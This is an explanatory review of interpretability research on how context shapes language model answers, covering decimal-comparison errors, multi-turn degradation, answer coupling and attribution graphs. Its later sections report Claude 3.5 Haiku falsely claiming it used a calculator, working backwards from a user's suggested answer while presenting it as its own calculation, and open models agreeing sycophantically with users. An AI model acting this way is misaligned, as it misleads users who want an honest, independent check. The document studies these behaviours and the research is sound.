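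The pattern seems much more likely to come from a mistake in how the code selects heads than from an accident of training. If exactly 16 of the 32 heads could repair the error, the probability that they would be the even-numbered ones by chance is about 1 in 600 million.

The reported amount of testing also doesn't match the stated computing time. Sandoval describes testing every combination of one to 16 heads in each group, 50 times each, which makes 131,070 combinations and about 6.6 million runs. Finishing these in the reported four to five hours, with one prompt processed at a time, would require more than 360 complete answers per second from a model with 8 billion parameters.

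Sandoval argues that the model needs at least eight even-numbered heads because comparing numbers requires five features, which are patterns of internal activity. According to Sandoval, each even-numbered head activates two or three of these features, and any eight together activate all five. If so, each feature can be missing from at most seven heads, and a set of seven lacks that feature only if it consists of exactly those heads. With five features, at most five of the 11,440 possible sets of seven could fail, yet Sandoval reports that all of them do.

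A sharp threshold could simply result from small, similar contributions adding up. Suppose M is −1.5 in the failing format and each patched head raises it by 0.2. Patching seven heads leaves M at −0.1 and the answer wrong. Patching an eighth raises M to +0.1, which makes the answer right and takes the success rate from 0% to 100%. The jump therefore doesn't establish Sandoval's conclusion that the model switches between discrete modes. But this explanation requires the heads to be very similar, since the eight weakest together would have to contribute more than the seven strongest.

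The claim that even and odd heads play different roles is not established, and it seems to have no published replication. The claim that layer 10's attention matters is more plausible, but it needs to be tested again with aligned prompts and more numbers. The original results are also hard to check because the paper's links to the saved activations and the demonstration still contain the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME".

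### Neurons that respond to Bible verses

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had published a different account of the same error in October 2024. Its tool, Monitor, shows which neurons (single units inside an MLP) are active when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes a prompt. The tool groups neurons by automatically written descriptions of the text that activates them, and a user can turn a group up or down and see how the answer changes.

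When the model compared 9.8 and 9.11, Monitor found groups of neurons associated with Bible verses and the attacks of September 11. Both associations are plausible because 9/11 is a date and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Removing the Bible-verse neurons raised accuracy on number comparisons by 21 percentage points. This result is better evidence than fixing a single prompt because it suggests that these neurons contribute to errors on more than one pair of numbers.

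The result doesn't prove that the model mistakes decimals for Bible verses, because a neuron that is active on verses may also respond to other numbers with the same structure, such as section numbers and software versions. Removing (ablating) the neuron can also disturb functions unrelated to its description.

Finding neurons this way is easy. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the lab's launch announcement, a user described asking Llama how many times the letter r occurs in "berry", to which it answered zero. The user saw that neurons related to Indian currency were active ("Rs" stands for rupees), suppressed them, and got the correct answer, two. But someone who tries several groups of neurons until the answer changes will sometimes find one that works by accident. The 21-point gain in accuracy is more convincing than this single corrected answer because it covers number comparisons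 in general.

### How both accounts could be true

The two accounts answer different questions. Bible-verse neurons could favour 9.11 in every format, while layer 10's attention determines whether the evidence for 9.8 is strong enough to outweigh them. In an invented example, the neurons lower M by 1.5 in both formats. The evidence for 9.8 contributes 2 in the plain format but only 1 in the question-and-answer format:

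| Condition | Evidence for 9.8 | Effect of the neurons | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Question and answer | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Question and answer, neurons removed | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Question and answer, attention restored | 2 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

Either repair gives the right answer, so the success of one doesn't rule out the other.

The two accounts could also describe parts of the same process. Layer 10's attention could make the model treat 9.11 as a verse or a date, which would then activate the neurons in later layers. Sandoval found some evidence against this by comparing ten neurons that respond to "9.11" across the plain and chat formats. The most active one measured 1.68 in the plain format and 1.80 in the chat template, and the others also changed by at most 0.12. But the comparison covered only ten neurons, and small changes across many neurons could add up.

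An investigator could separate the possibilities by restoring layer 10's attention while holding the Bible-verse neurons at their values from the failing run. If M stays negative, the attention acts mainly through those neurons. If M still becomes positive, the attention can change the answer without them. The test would need many number pairs in both orders, aligned prompts, and a control group of equally active neurons with unrelated descriptions. A second test would remove the Bible-verse neurons in the plain format, where M should also rise if they favour 9.11 in every format.

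## A model's own earlier answer

An investigator wrote the context in the cases so far, but in a conversation the model writes much of it, because each of its replies becomes part of the prompt for the next. An early answer can therefore affect later ones even if nobody states an opinion or asks the model to be consistent.

### Performance lost over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared giving a model a whole task in one message with revealing it in pieces. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later turns. Fifteen models worked through 600 such instructions, including code, database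 queries and arithmetic, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

Performance was 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. It was only about 5% lower when the same pieces came as a list in a single message, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models' best runs got somewhat worse, but the gap between the best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled. Models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with guesses and then relied on that attempt. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the loss to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it. They reduced the loss by having a mediator rewrite vague messages as explicit instructions.

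Laban and colleagues showed that earlier turns lower a model's score even when the last message contains everything the model needs. They ended the split conversation with a message that repeated every piece. GPT-4o then scored 76.6%, up from 59.1% without that message, but it scored 90.9% when it received the same pieces in a list with no conversation before it. The earlier turns account for this 14-point difference.

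The earlier conversation includes the user's messages as well as the model's. To separate the effects of the two, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed finished conversations but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." Across five models, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Splitting the tasks had lowered scores by between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B), so removing the model's replies recovers little of the loss on average.

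That average combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the replies raised the score by 0.223 on tasks that require calling software functions and lowered it by 0.133 on coding tasks, probably because earlier drafts of a program are useful. On tasks with a right or wrong result, it turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. Some of these results would have changed in any rerun, but on 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, removing the replies raised the score by 0.358 more than regenerating the last answer with the history intact.

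*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found errors or habits carried over from earlier replies in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's turns in real conversations. In one example, a user asked for code that used one analysis method, UMAP, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with filler of the same length, the carried-over errors and habits disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This suggests that length alone was not the cause, although a judge looking for carried-over errors could hardly find any once the replies were gone.

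### Two conversations that differ in one token

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time with "Acknowledged.", but a whole reply differs from that word in many ways at once. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested one-word answers in 22 open models, 19 instruction-tuned and three base, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The test asks six yes/no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. Asking each pair of questions about the same subject in both orders gives 3,600 ordered pairs.

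The system prompt tells the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey, using only "Yes" or "No". Armstrong writes the first answer into the model's turn and then asks the second question. The two versions of a conversation differ only in one token, the first answer, so any difference in the model's computation must start there. The matched controls in earlier cases only approximate this.

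The log-odds of "Yes" are the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". Coupling is the change in the log-odds for the second question:

coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

In an example with invented numbers, a model is asked "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess mainly a hobby?" It answers "Yes" to the second question with a probability of 20% if its first answer was "Yes" and 60% if it was "No". The log-odds are ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the coupling, which is the difference between them, is about −1.79. The odds of a second "Yes" are therefore one sixth as high after a first "Yes" as after a first "No". A positive coupling would mean that a first "Yes" makes a second "Yes" more likely.

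The same coupling could also move a probability from 99.97% to 99.8%, which would almost never change the answer. This matters because the instruction-tuned models, when given the second question alone, assigned their answer a probability of at least 99% in two thirds of the pairs. On average, the first answer changed the probability of "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models and by 71 points in the other, Qwen3-0.6B.

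Contextual entrainment would make a model more likely to repeat "Yes" after "Yes", so it predicts positive coupling. That fits the results for Qwen3-0.6B, where all pairs had positive coupling, and for the base version of Mistral-7B, where 93% did. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, only 19% of pairs did, so some other mechanism must outweigh the tendency to repeat.

Coupling is not necessarily an error either. Someone who considers chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby, and someone who calls most politicians honest should probably call them trustworthy too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) notes that people's survey answers also depend on the order of the questions. Armstrong's measure quantifies how much an answer matters later, but not how much it should matter.

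### The direction written by an answer

To find what the first answer leaves behind, Armstrong compares the residual stream at the answer token in the two versions. For each question and layer,

commitment direction = state after "Yes" − state after "No"

The calculation uses only the conversation up to the first answer, before the model has seen the second question. Armstrong then computes the cosine similarity between the directions for two questions. The similarity is 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

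Pairs with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling. The rank correlation was between 0.43 (Qwen3-0.6B) and 0.85 (Llama-3.1-70B) on subjects that Armstrong had not used to choose the layer. It was still 0.27 to 0.68 after adjusting for similarity in the questions' wording and internal states, which could otherwise have explained the result. In models with random weights it was mostly close to zero.

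The similarity can't fully explain the coupling, because it is the same whichever question comes first, while coupling can depend on the order. Armstrong tested the role of the second question by adding a fixed step along a direction shared by many questions and recording how the second answer changed. This change predicted the coupling in nearly every model tested, but the strength of the first question's effect along the shared direction did not. Whether a "Yes" raises or lowers the next answer therefore depends mainly on how the model uses that direction when it answers the second question.

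The name "commitment" is stronger than the measurement supports, because the difference between the two states may partly reflect the fact that the last answer was the word "Yes", regardless of who gave it. Attributing the same answer to another speaker would help separate a model's own commitment from its response to the word "Yes".

### Removing one direction

Directional ablation removes the information along one direction. It uses the same formula as Minder and colleagues' switch between prompt and memory, with c set to the state's average value along that direction in ordinary text. The state's component along the direction therefore no longer depends on whether the first answer was "Yes" or "No".

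Armstrong averaged the commitment directions of all the questions to get one shared direction per layer, then removed it at every token position in the layers where later positions pick up the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, these were layers 4 to 20 of 32. At most 15% of the coupling remained in any model, and at most 17% when Armstrong sorted the pairs by the model's confidence. Removing a random direction from the same layers left 75% to 106% of the coupling.

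This is strong evidence that the effect passes through the shared direction, but the edit is larger than "one direction" suggests, because the vector differs from layer to layer and the edit also changes the tokens of the second question. Removing the direction only at the answer token in a single layer left 16% to 88% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models. The final test used new subjects but not new questions, since the average included "Is x a sport?" for other activities.

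The remaining share can also miss some influence. It is the slope of the new couplings against the old ones, so if couplings of +2 and −2 both became +1, the slope would be 0 even though the first answer still affected both pairs. A low share shows that the original pattern is gone, but the first answer may still have an effect.

### Ten heads in small models and large ones

To find the heads that read the first answer, Armstrong ranked heads by attribution patching and then tested the top ten with real patches. These patches copied their outputs from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation at every position after the first answer.

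| Models | Share of the coupling carried by the top ten heads |
|---|---|
| Three smallest instruction-tuned models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) | 106–144% |
| Three base models (4 to 7.6 billion) | 106–134% |
| Instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion | 41–79% |
| Instruction-tuned models of 70 to 72 billion | 28–40% |

Ten random heads accounted for at most 10%. A share above 100% means that other heads have the opposite effect, and the coupling did reverse in those models when Armstrong disabled the top ten.

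Armstrong concludes that the circuit spreads across more heads as models grow. Part of this trend comes from using ten heads for every model, regardless of size. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 336 attention heads and Qwen2.5-72B has 5,120, so ten heads are 3% of the smaller model's heads and 0.2% of the larger model's. Comparing equal percentages of heads would be fairer.

The share of the coupling carried by the top ten heads also depends on training, even among models of the same size. In Qwen2.5-7B, it is 106% in the base version and 41% in the instruction-tuned version, although both have the same number of heads. In Qwen3-4B, it is 134% in the base model, 69% in the first instruction-tuned model and 124% in a later one, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. These differences are as large as much of the change across model sizes.

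Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than model size. In Qwen2.5 models, where several heads share some of their weights, disabling one to six heads did 80% of the possible damage in most tests. In the older Pythia models, whose heads share no weights, dozens often had to be disabled. But Venkatesh tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and all of Armstrong's models have shared weights, so sharing doesn't prevent the spread that Armstrong found. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head for two different tasks was in the first attention layer. Disabling it may damage something that every task needs, whereas Armstrong's patches restore only the difference between "Yes" and "No".

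### A system prompt that reverses the sign

Instruction tuning also changes which way the second answer moves. In the three base models, a step towards "Yes" along the shared direction moved the second answer towards "No" for 0% to 21% of questions. In their instruction-tuned versions, it did so for 14% to 49%, and in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 96%. The comparison covers only three pairs of models, and some of the figures are unstable. For Gemma-2-9B, the average is 33%, with a standard deviation of 35 points across three sets of subjects.

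Changing the system prompt produced the clearest reversal. Armstrong replaced the survey prompt with "You are a helpful assistant", kept the request for a one-word answer, and ranked the heads again in six models. In five of them, the two rankings were similar (correlations of 0.65 to 0.86), and the top ten heads from the survey still carried 52% to 88% of the coupling.

In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the correlation was −0.31, and the same ten heads contributed −70% of the coupling, so they now reduced it. The share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%. The logical relation between the questions is the same under both prompts, so it can't explain both patterns. The similarity of the commitment directions still predicted the coupling (correlation 0.60).

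The heads that form a circuit in a small model therefore may not do the same work as the corresponding heads in a large one. Disabling those ten heads to make an assistant's answers more independent would probably strengthen the coupling instead, even in the same model. The method for finding the direction worked in all 22 models, but each model needed its own vectors.

A small model can still help locate the important parts of a larger one. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a method that predicts them from the importance of the small model's parts. The method worked best between Llama-3 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, and less well across larger gaps in size. Its predictions need to be checked with patching tests in the larger model, using the system prompt that model will have in use.

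### The cost of removal and the first token

Removing the shared direction can damage the model. To check for this, Armstrong measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text, and the share of questions that kept the same answer when asked alone.

| Model | Perplexity, direction removed everywhere | Answers kept | Perplexity, first token spared | Answers kept |
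|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | × 15.40 | 83% | × 1.10 | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | × 1.86 | 72% | × 1.00 | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | × 1.81 | 93% | × 1.00 | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | × 1.44 | 66% | × 1.01 | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | × 1.15 | 30% | × 1.00 | 91% |
| Other 14 instruction-tuned models | × 1.00–1.08 | 59–98% | × 1.00–1.01 | 78–99% |

Nearly all of the damage to text prediction comes from editing the first token of the prompt. Language models attend heavily to this token, a pattern that Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) call an attention sink in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* One explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read puts its weight there. Another, reported in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), is that the model stores information at the sink for later use. According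 to the same paper, perplexity rises by orders of magnitude when a model loses access to the first few tokens of a long text, and recovers when the model can attend to four of them again.

The first token also has a few extremely large internal values because of its position. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary produce these values when placed first.

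This token comes before the first answer, so its state is identical in the "Yes" and "No" conversations and can't carry that answer. Sparing it should therefore preserve little of the coupling. With the first token spared, at most 14% of the coupling remained in the instruction-tuned models. Perplexity rose by no more than 1.3% in 18 of the 19 models, and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B.

The effect on single answers is harder to avoid. With the shared direction removed, 16 of the 19 models kept at least 90% of these answers, but Qwen2.5-0.5B kept 78%, Qwen3-4B 66% and Qwen3-1.7B 60%. In these three models, the direction apparently also affects whether the model says "Yes" or "No" when there is no earlier question. Removing it makes the second answer depend less on the first, but that answer can then differ from the one the model would have given without an earlier question.

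### From one word to a conversation

Armstrong chose the models' first answers for them. In half of the conversations about whether chess is a game, the model had to continue from "No", even if it would have answered "Yes". Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used the models' own answers. They asked for the latitude of a city and then asked again, in most cases with advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. This shows that an answer the model chose freely also affects its later answer, at least when the same question is repeated.

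A survey answer is also a single word, while the replies in Laban and colleagues' conversations contain guesses, explanations and drafts. These give the model far more to copy or build on in later turns than a "Yes" does. They may also affect the model through many tokens, and a direction measured at one answer token could miss that effect.

Li and colleagues looked for internal signs of such influence in Qwen3-14B on three tasks involving function calls, code and descriptions of tables. Replacing one earlier reply changed later internal states slightly more when the replacement improved the result than when it made no difference. Their other measures, including attention to the earlier reply and the effect of blocking that attention, varied by task, and they found no single sign that worked for all three.

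Armstrong also studied Qwen3-14B, where removing the shared direction left 9% of the coupling between survey answers. Removing the same direction during Li and colleagues' conversations would test whether it matters beyond yes/no questions. If it does, later answers should change much as they do when "Acknowledged." replaces the earlier replies. If the scores stay the same, longer replies must influence later answers through something other than this direction.

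## A user's suggested answer, traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

People who ask a model to check a calculation often mention the answer they got. If the model can't do the calculation, it can still write out steps that end at the user's number. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It uses attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how recognisable concepts inside the model activate one another and produce the output. Unlike patching, an attribution graph needs no second prompt for comparison.

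### Replacing the MLPs with features

Individual MLP neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of artificial neurons called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training adjusts the features to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with as few features active at each token as possible. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

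The substitute is far from perfect. Its normalised reconstruction error in Haiku is 21.7%. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, replacing all the MLPs with the best transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged in only 50% of cases, although Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest predictions. To study a particular prompt, they therefore make three adjustments:

1. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP. The substitute's output for this prompt then matches the model's exactly.
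2. They freeze the attention patterns, so each head gives every token position the same weight as in the real run.
3. They freeze the normalisation, the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer.

After this, one feature's effect on another is simply a product:

effect of feature A on feature C = activation of A × fixed weight from A to C

C's input is the sum of these effects, and C becomes active only if that sum exceeds its threshold. Attribution patching uses a similar product to approximate how the real model would respond to a change. Here the product gives the exact effect, but only in the substitute model, which may reach the same output as the real model by a different mechanism.

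### A graph with three features

Suppose feature A stands for the user's answer of 4, feature B stands for dividing by 5, and feature C stands for 0.8. The numbers are invented.

| Input to C | Activation | Weight | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the user's answer is 4 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B: divide by 5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Error term | | | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 2.9 |

If C's threshold is 2.0, C is active at 2.9. The weight from C to the logit of "8" is 0.4, so C raises that logit by 2.9 × 0.4 = 1.16. The path from A through C supplies 3.0 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 of this.

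Removing A lowers the logit by more than that. The input to C falls to 1.4, below the threshold, so C becomes inactive and the logit loses the full 1.16. Removing B has the same result, since the input is then 1.7. C is active only when both the user's answer and the division are present, which the numbers on the links don't show by themselves.

A real graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune the features and links that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group related features by hand, which requires some subjective judgement.

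The pruned graph is a hypothesis about the real model, and researchers test it by changing features in that model. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This test is convincing because the researchers could use the graph to predict a specific new answer. Damaging the model could also stop it from outputting "Austin", but would be unlikely to produce the capital of California.

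Graphs are less reliable over long chains. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature in the real model. When they made the same change in the substitute model and the real one, the resulting shifts were similar one layer later (cosine similarity about 0.8) but diverged considerably over later layers.

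### Working backwards from 4

In the arithmetic case, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote in its solution that the value was 0.8, which makes the final answer 4.

In the attribution graph, features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activate features for dividing by 5. These activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "4 / 5 → 0.8", which in turn activates features that make the digit 8 a more likely output. The model thus worked backwards from the user's answer to an intermediate value that would produce it. Some of the information about multiplying by 5 came from the model's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5", so its earlier words also helped determine the number.

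The answer alone would not reveal this. If 23,423 is in radians, its cosine is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so the model's value happens to be nearly right. Lindsey and colleagues compared the case with two others:

| Calculation | User's suggestion | What the model wrote | What the graph indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of 23,423 | none | that it had used a calculator | a guess |
| Cosine of 23,423 | final answer is 4 | 0.8, as a step in the calculation | 4 divided by 5 |
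| Square root of 0.64 | final answer, varied in a later test | 0.8 | the square root of 64 |

The model had no calculator, so its claim to have used one in the first case was false. The evidence that it guessed is weaker, because a real calculation could be hidden in the error terms. Lindsey and colleagues also note that the model might favour certain digits, since the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1.

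The most persuasive result is visible in the model's output alone. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggested answer to the cosine problem, which the model couldn't calculate, its steps consistently led to the new number. In the square-root problem, which it could calculate, the model kept reaching the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8. Suppressing "4 / 5 → 0.8" or the features that favour 8 also made an answer beginning with 8 less likely. The effect of suppressing the features that favour 8 is close to inevitable, since they act directly on the output. The effect of suppressing the division features is more informative, because a model that simply copied the user's number, as in contextual entrainment, would not need them.

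The model's fault was presenting 0.8 as the result of its own calculation, so a user who wanted an independent check received their own answer back. Using the suggestion is not in itself an error, since a person who can't calculate a cosine might reasonably trust someone who says they have. Lindsey and colleagues call the model's behavior motivated reasoning. They describe their example as somewhat artificial and acknowledge that they had a clear guess about what they would find, so the example doesn't show that graphs would expose such reasoning when nobody suspects it.

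### A preschool student and the square root of 27

A system prompt can also make a model give a worse answer than it could otherwise. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small experiment in which the system prompt told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and should answer directly. When asked for the square root of 27, the model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It correctly answered 3√3 when it had no system prompt or was told it was a graduate student.

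The graph contains a path from the preschool student to children of preschool age, then to role-playing as a child, and finally to "I don't know". The prompt never mentions a child or an age. A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also influences the answer. It is active for the square root of 27 under both personas, so difficulty alone doesn't cause the refusal. It is inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschool persona answers. When the researcher activated it there, the persona became more likely to refuse.

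This refusal follows the system prompt, so counting it as a failure of mathematics would be misleading. It also shows that "I don't know" can depend on the role a model is playing, even when the model can answer. The evidence for the path is preliminary, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In another test, tripling the activation of one child-related feature made the model give its age as five. That confirms that the feature can produce role-play, but not that it leads to "I don't know" on hard problems.

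### Why the model attended to the suggestion

Frozen attention is the most serious weakness of these graphs for explaining context effects, because context can affect the answer only through attention heads. In the three-feature example, the weight of 0.5 from A to C depends on the share of a head's attention that goes to the user's answer. If that share is 80%, lowering it to 20% would reduce the weight to 0.125 and A's contribution to 0.375, leaving C inactive with an input of 1.775. The graph does not explain why the share is 80%, although the share determines whether the suggestion has any effect.

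Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the cosine case. They suspect that features related to sycophancy (excessive agreement with a user) or to the use of hints may direct attention to the user's answer, but their method doesn't trace the causes of attention. The standard interventions don't show these causes either, because Ameisen and colleagues keep attention frozen in those too.

Sometimes the graph omits the step that would explain the answer. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. In the graph, the answer "B" traces back to the letter B in the prompt, but the graph doesn't show how the model chose that option over the other two.

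Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and their graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. A clear graph for one prompt is therefore evidence that a mechanism exists, but little evidence of how common it is.

### Explaining an attention pattern

A head decides how much to attend to an earlier position by comparing two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break this comparison into pairs of features. Leaving aside bias and error terms,

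attention score = sum over all pairs of (activation of query feature × activation of key feature × fixed weight)

In an invented version of the World War II question, a feature for "a multiple-choice answer is due" has an activation of 2 at the final position. A "correct answer" feature has an activation of 1.5 at the tokens of "1945", and the weight between the two features is 0.8. Multiplying the three numbers gives 2.4, which is the amount this pair adds to the attention score for 1945. If everything else is equal, the head attends to 1945 about 11 times as much as to either other option, because softmax turns a difference of 2.4 into a ratio of e^2.4.

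Kamath and colleagues found that the heads that carried the answer in Haiku attended to "correct answer" features in general, and more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice reply. To test this explanation, they suppressed these features on option B and added them to another option. They couldn't fully trace how the model had marked 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the earlier steps.

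Another of their examples is closer to a user's suggestion. Haiku had to answer yes or no when asked whether a banana is yellow, and separately whether it is red. The researchers expected it to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and others did so when it did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to check 18 + 5 = 23, using features for numbers that are 5 apart.

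A model can therefore judge a stated answer without first working out its own. If it checks a user's suggestion this way, it might accept a wrong number that has the right general properties. Kamath and colleagues did not re-examine the cosine problem, so this is only a possible explanation for why Haiku accepted the 4.

The method has drawbacks. It replaces the transcoder with features for the residual stream at every layer, because the number of possible chains of heads between distant transcoder features grows exponentially. As a result, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an explanation may apply only to the exact prompt. The method also explains the score for each position separately, although attention to one position depends on the scores of the others, so finding out why a head did not attend to the other positions still takes manual inspection.

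ACC++, a method from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, includes this competition and needs no trained substitute. It works backwards from the heads that affect the answer:

1. For each head and the position it attends to, it splits the residual stream into the contributions of all earlier parts of the model.
2. It separates each contribution into the directions that the head uses to compare queries with keys.
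3. It ranks the resulting pieces, which Franco and colleagues call signals, by their effect on the attention weight after softmax. It then subtracts them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. It repeats the process for the earlier heads that supplied those signals.

All of this uses values saved from a single run of the model. When Gemma-2 2B had to work out which of two people received something, the circuits averaged 87 nodes and 215 links, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 links for an earlier version of the method. At the last word of the Dallas prompt, an MLP adds information that makes one attention head respond to geographic associations. This head attends to "Dallas" and brings "Austin" to the last word.

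Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the signals and a second step check the descriptions. They counted a signal as interpretable if its description fitted the texts that activated it significantly better than random texts. By this lenient test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. Three models can't establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect clearer signals in a model as large as Haiku. ACC++ also traces why a head attended somewhere, but when the signal came from an MLP, it doesn't trace what caused the MLP to produce it, whereas the transcoder graph does.

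### Circuits made of neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and its errors leave part of the model unexplained. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, Transluce and Stanford, 2026) avoids both problems by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons. Neurons had looked unsuitable in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP's outputs, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Measuring the neurons before this mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

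Tests of the method on Llama-3.1-8B used sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject, such as "The parents are". Keeping about 200 neurons and setting everything else to its average gave near-perfect faithfulness. Removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, so the other neurons could produce little of that preference without them. These results are stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, though the task is simple.

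Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They found 257 neurons with a large influence, and the 23 they selected by hand fell into the same six groups as the features in Haiku. Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. In most of 50 questions of this kind, suppressing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. Finding similar steps in a different model, with different units, makes it less likely that the steps in Haiku were an artefact of the transcoder.

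The method still freezes attention, so it would not explain why a model attended to a user's suggestion. It also finds more neurons than researchers can easily interpret, and the 23 picked by hand are less than a tenth of them.

### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Studies of open models have looked more directly at how a user's suggestion influences the answer. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly without a suggestion but wrongly after the user had written, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

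To separate the effect of the user's opinion from the change in answer, Chen and colleagues also swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion, so that the correct answer moved from D to B, for example. The model's reply changes from D to B with either the opinion or the swap, but the user's opinion causes the change only in the first case. The researchers then copied the residual stream at the last position of the original prompt into each of the other prompts, layer by layer.

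In Llama, the patch began to restore the original answer at layer 17 when the letters had changed, but at around layer 12 when the user had stated an opinion. The opinion therefore reaches the last position several layers before the model selects an answer. Patching single heads showed that the same heads mattered in both comparisons from layer 17 on (correlation 0.85). In earlier layers, the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads mattered only when there was an opinion. Removing a few of these "opinion heads" eliminated most of the sycophantic answers in Llama and barely affected accuracy on the original questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the effect was spread across more heads.

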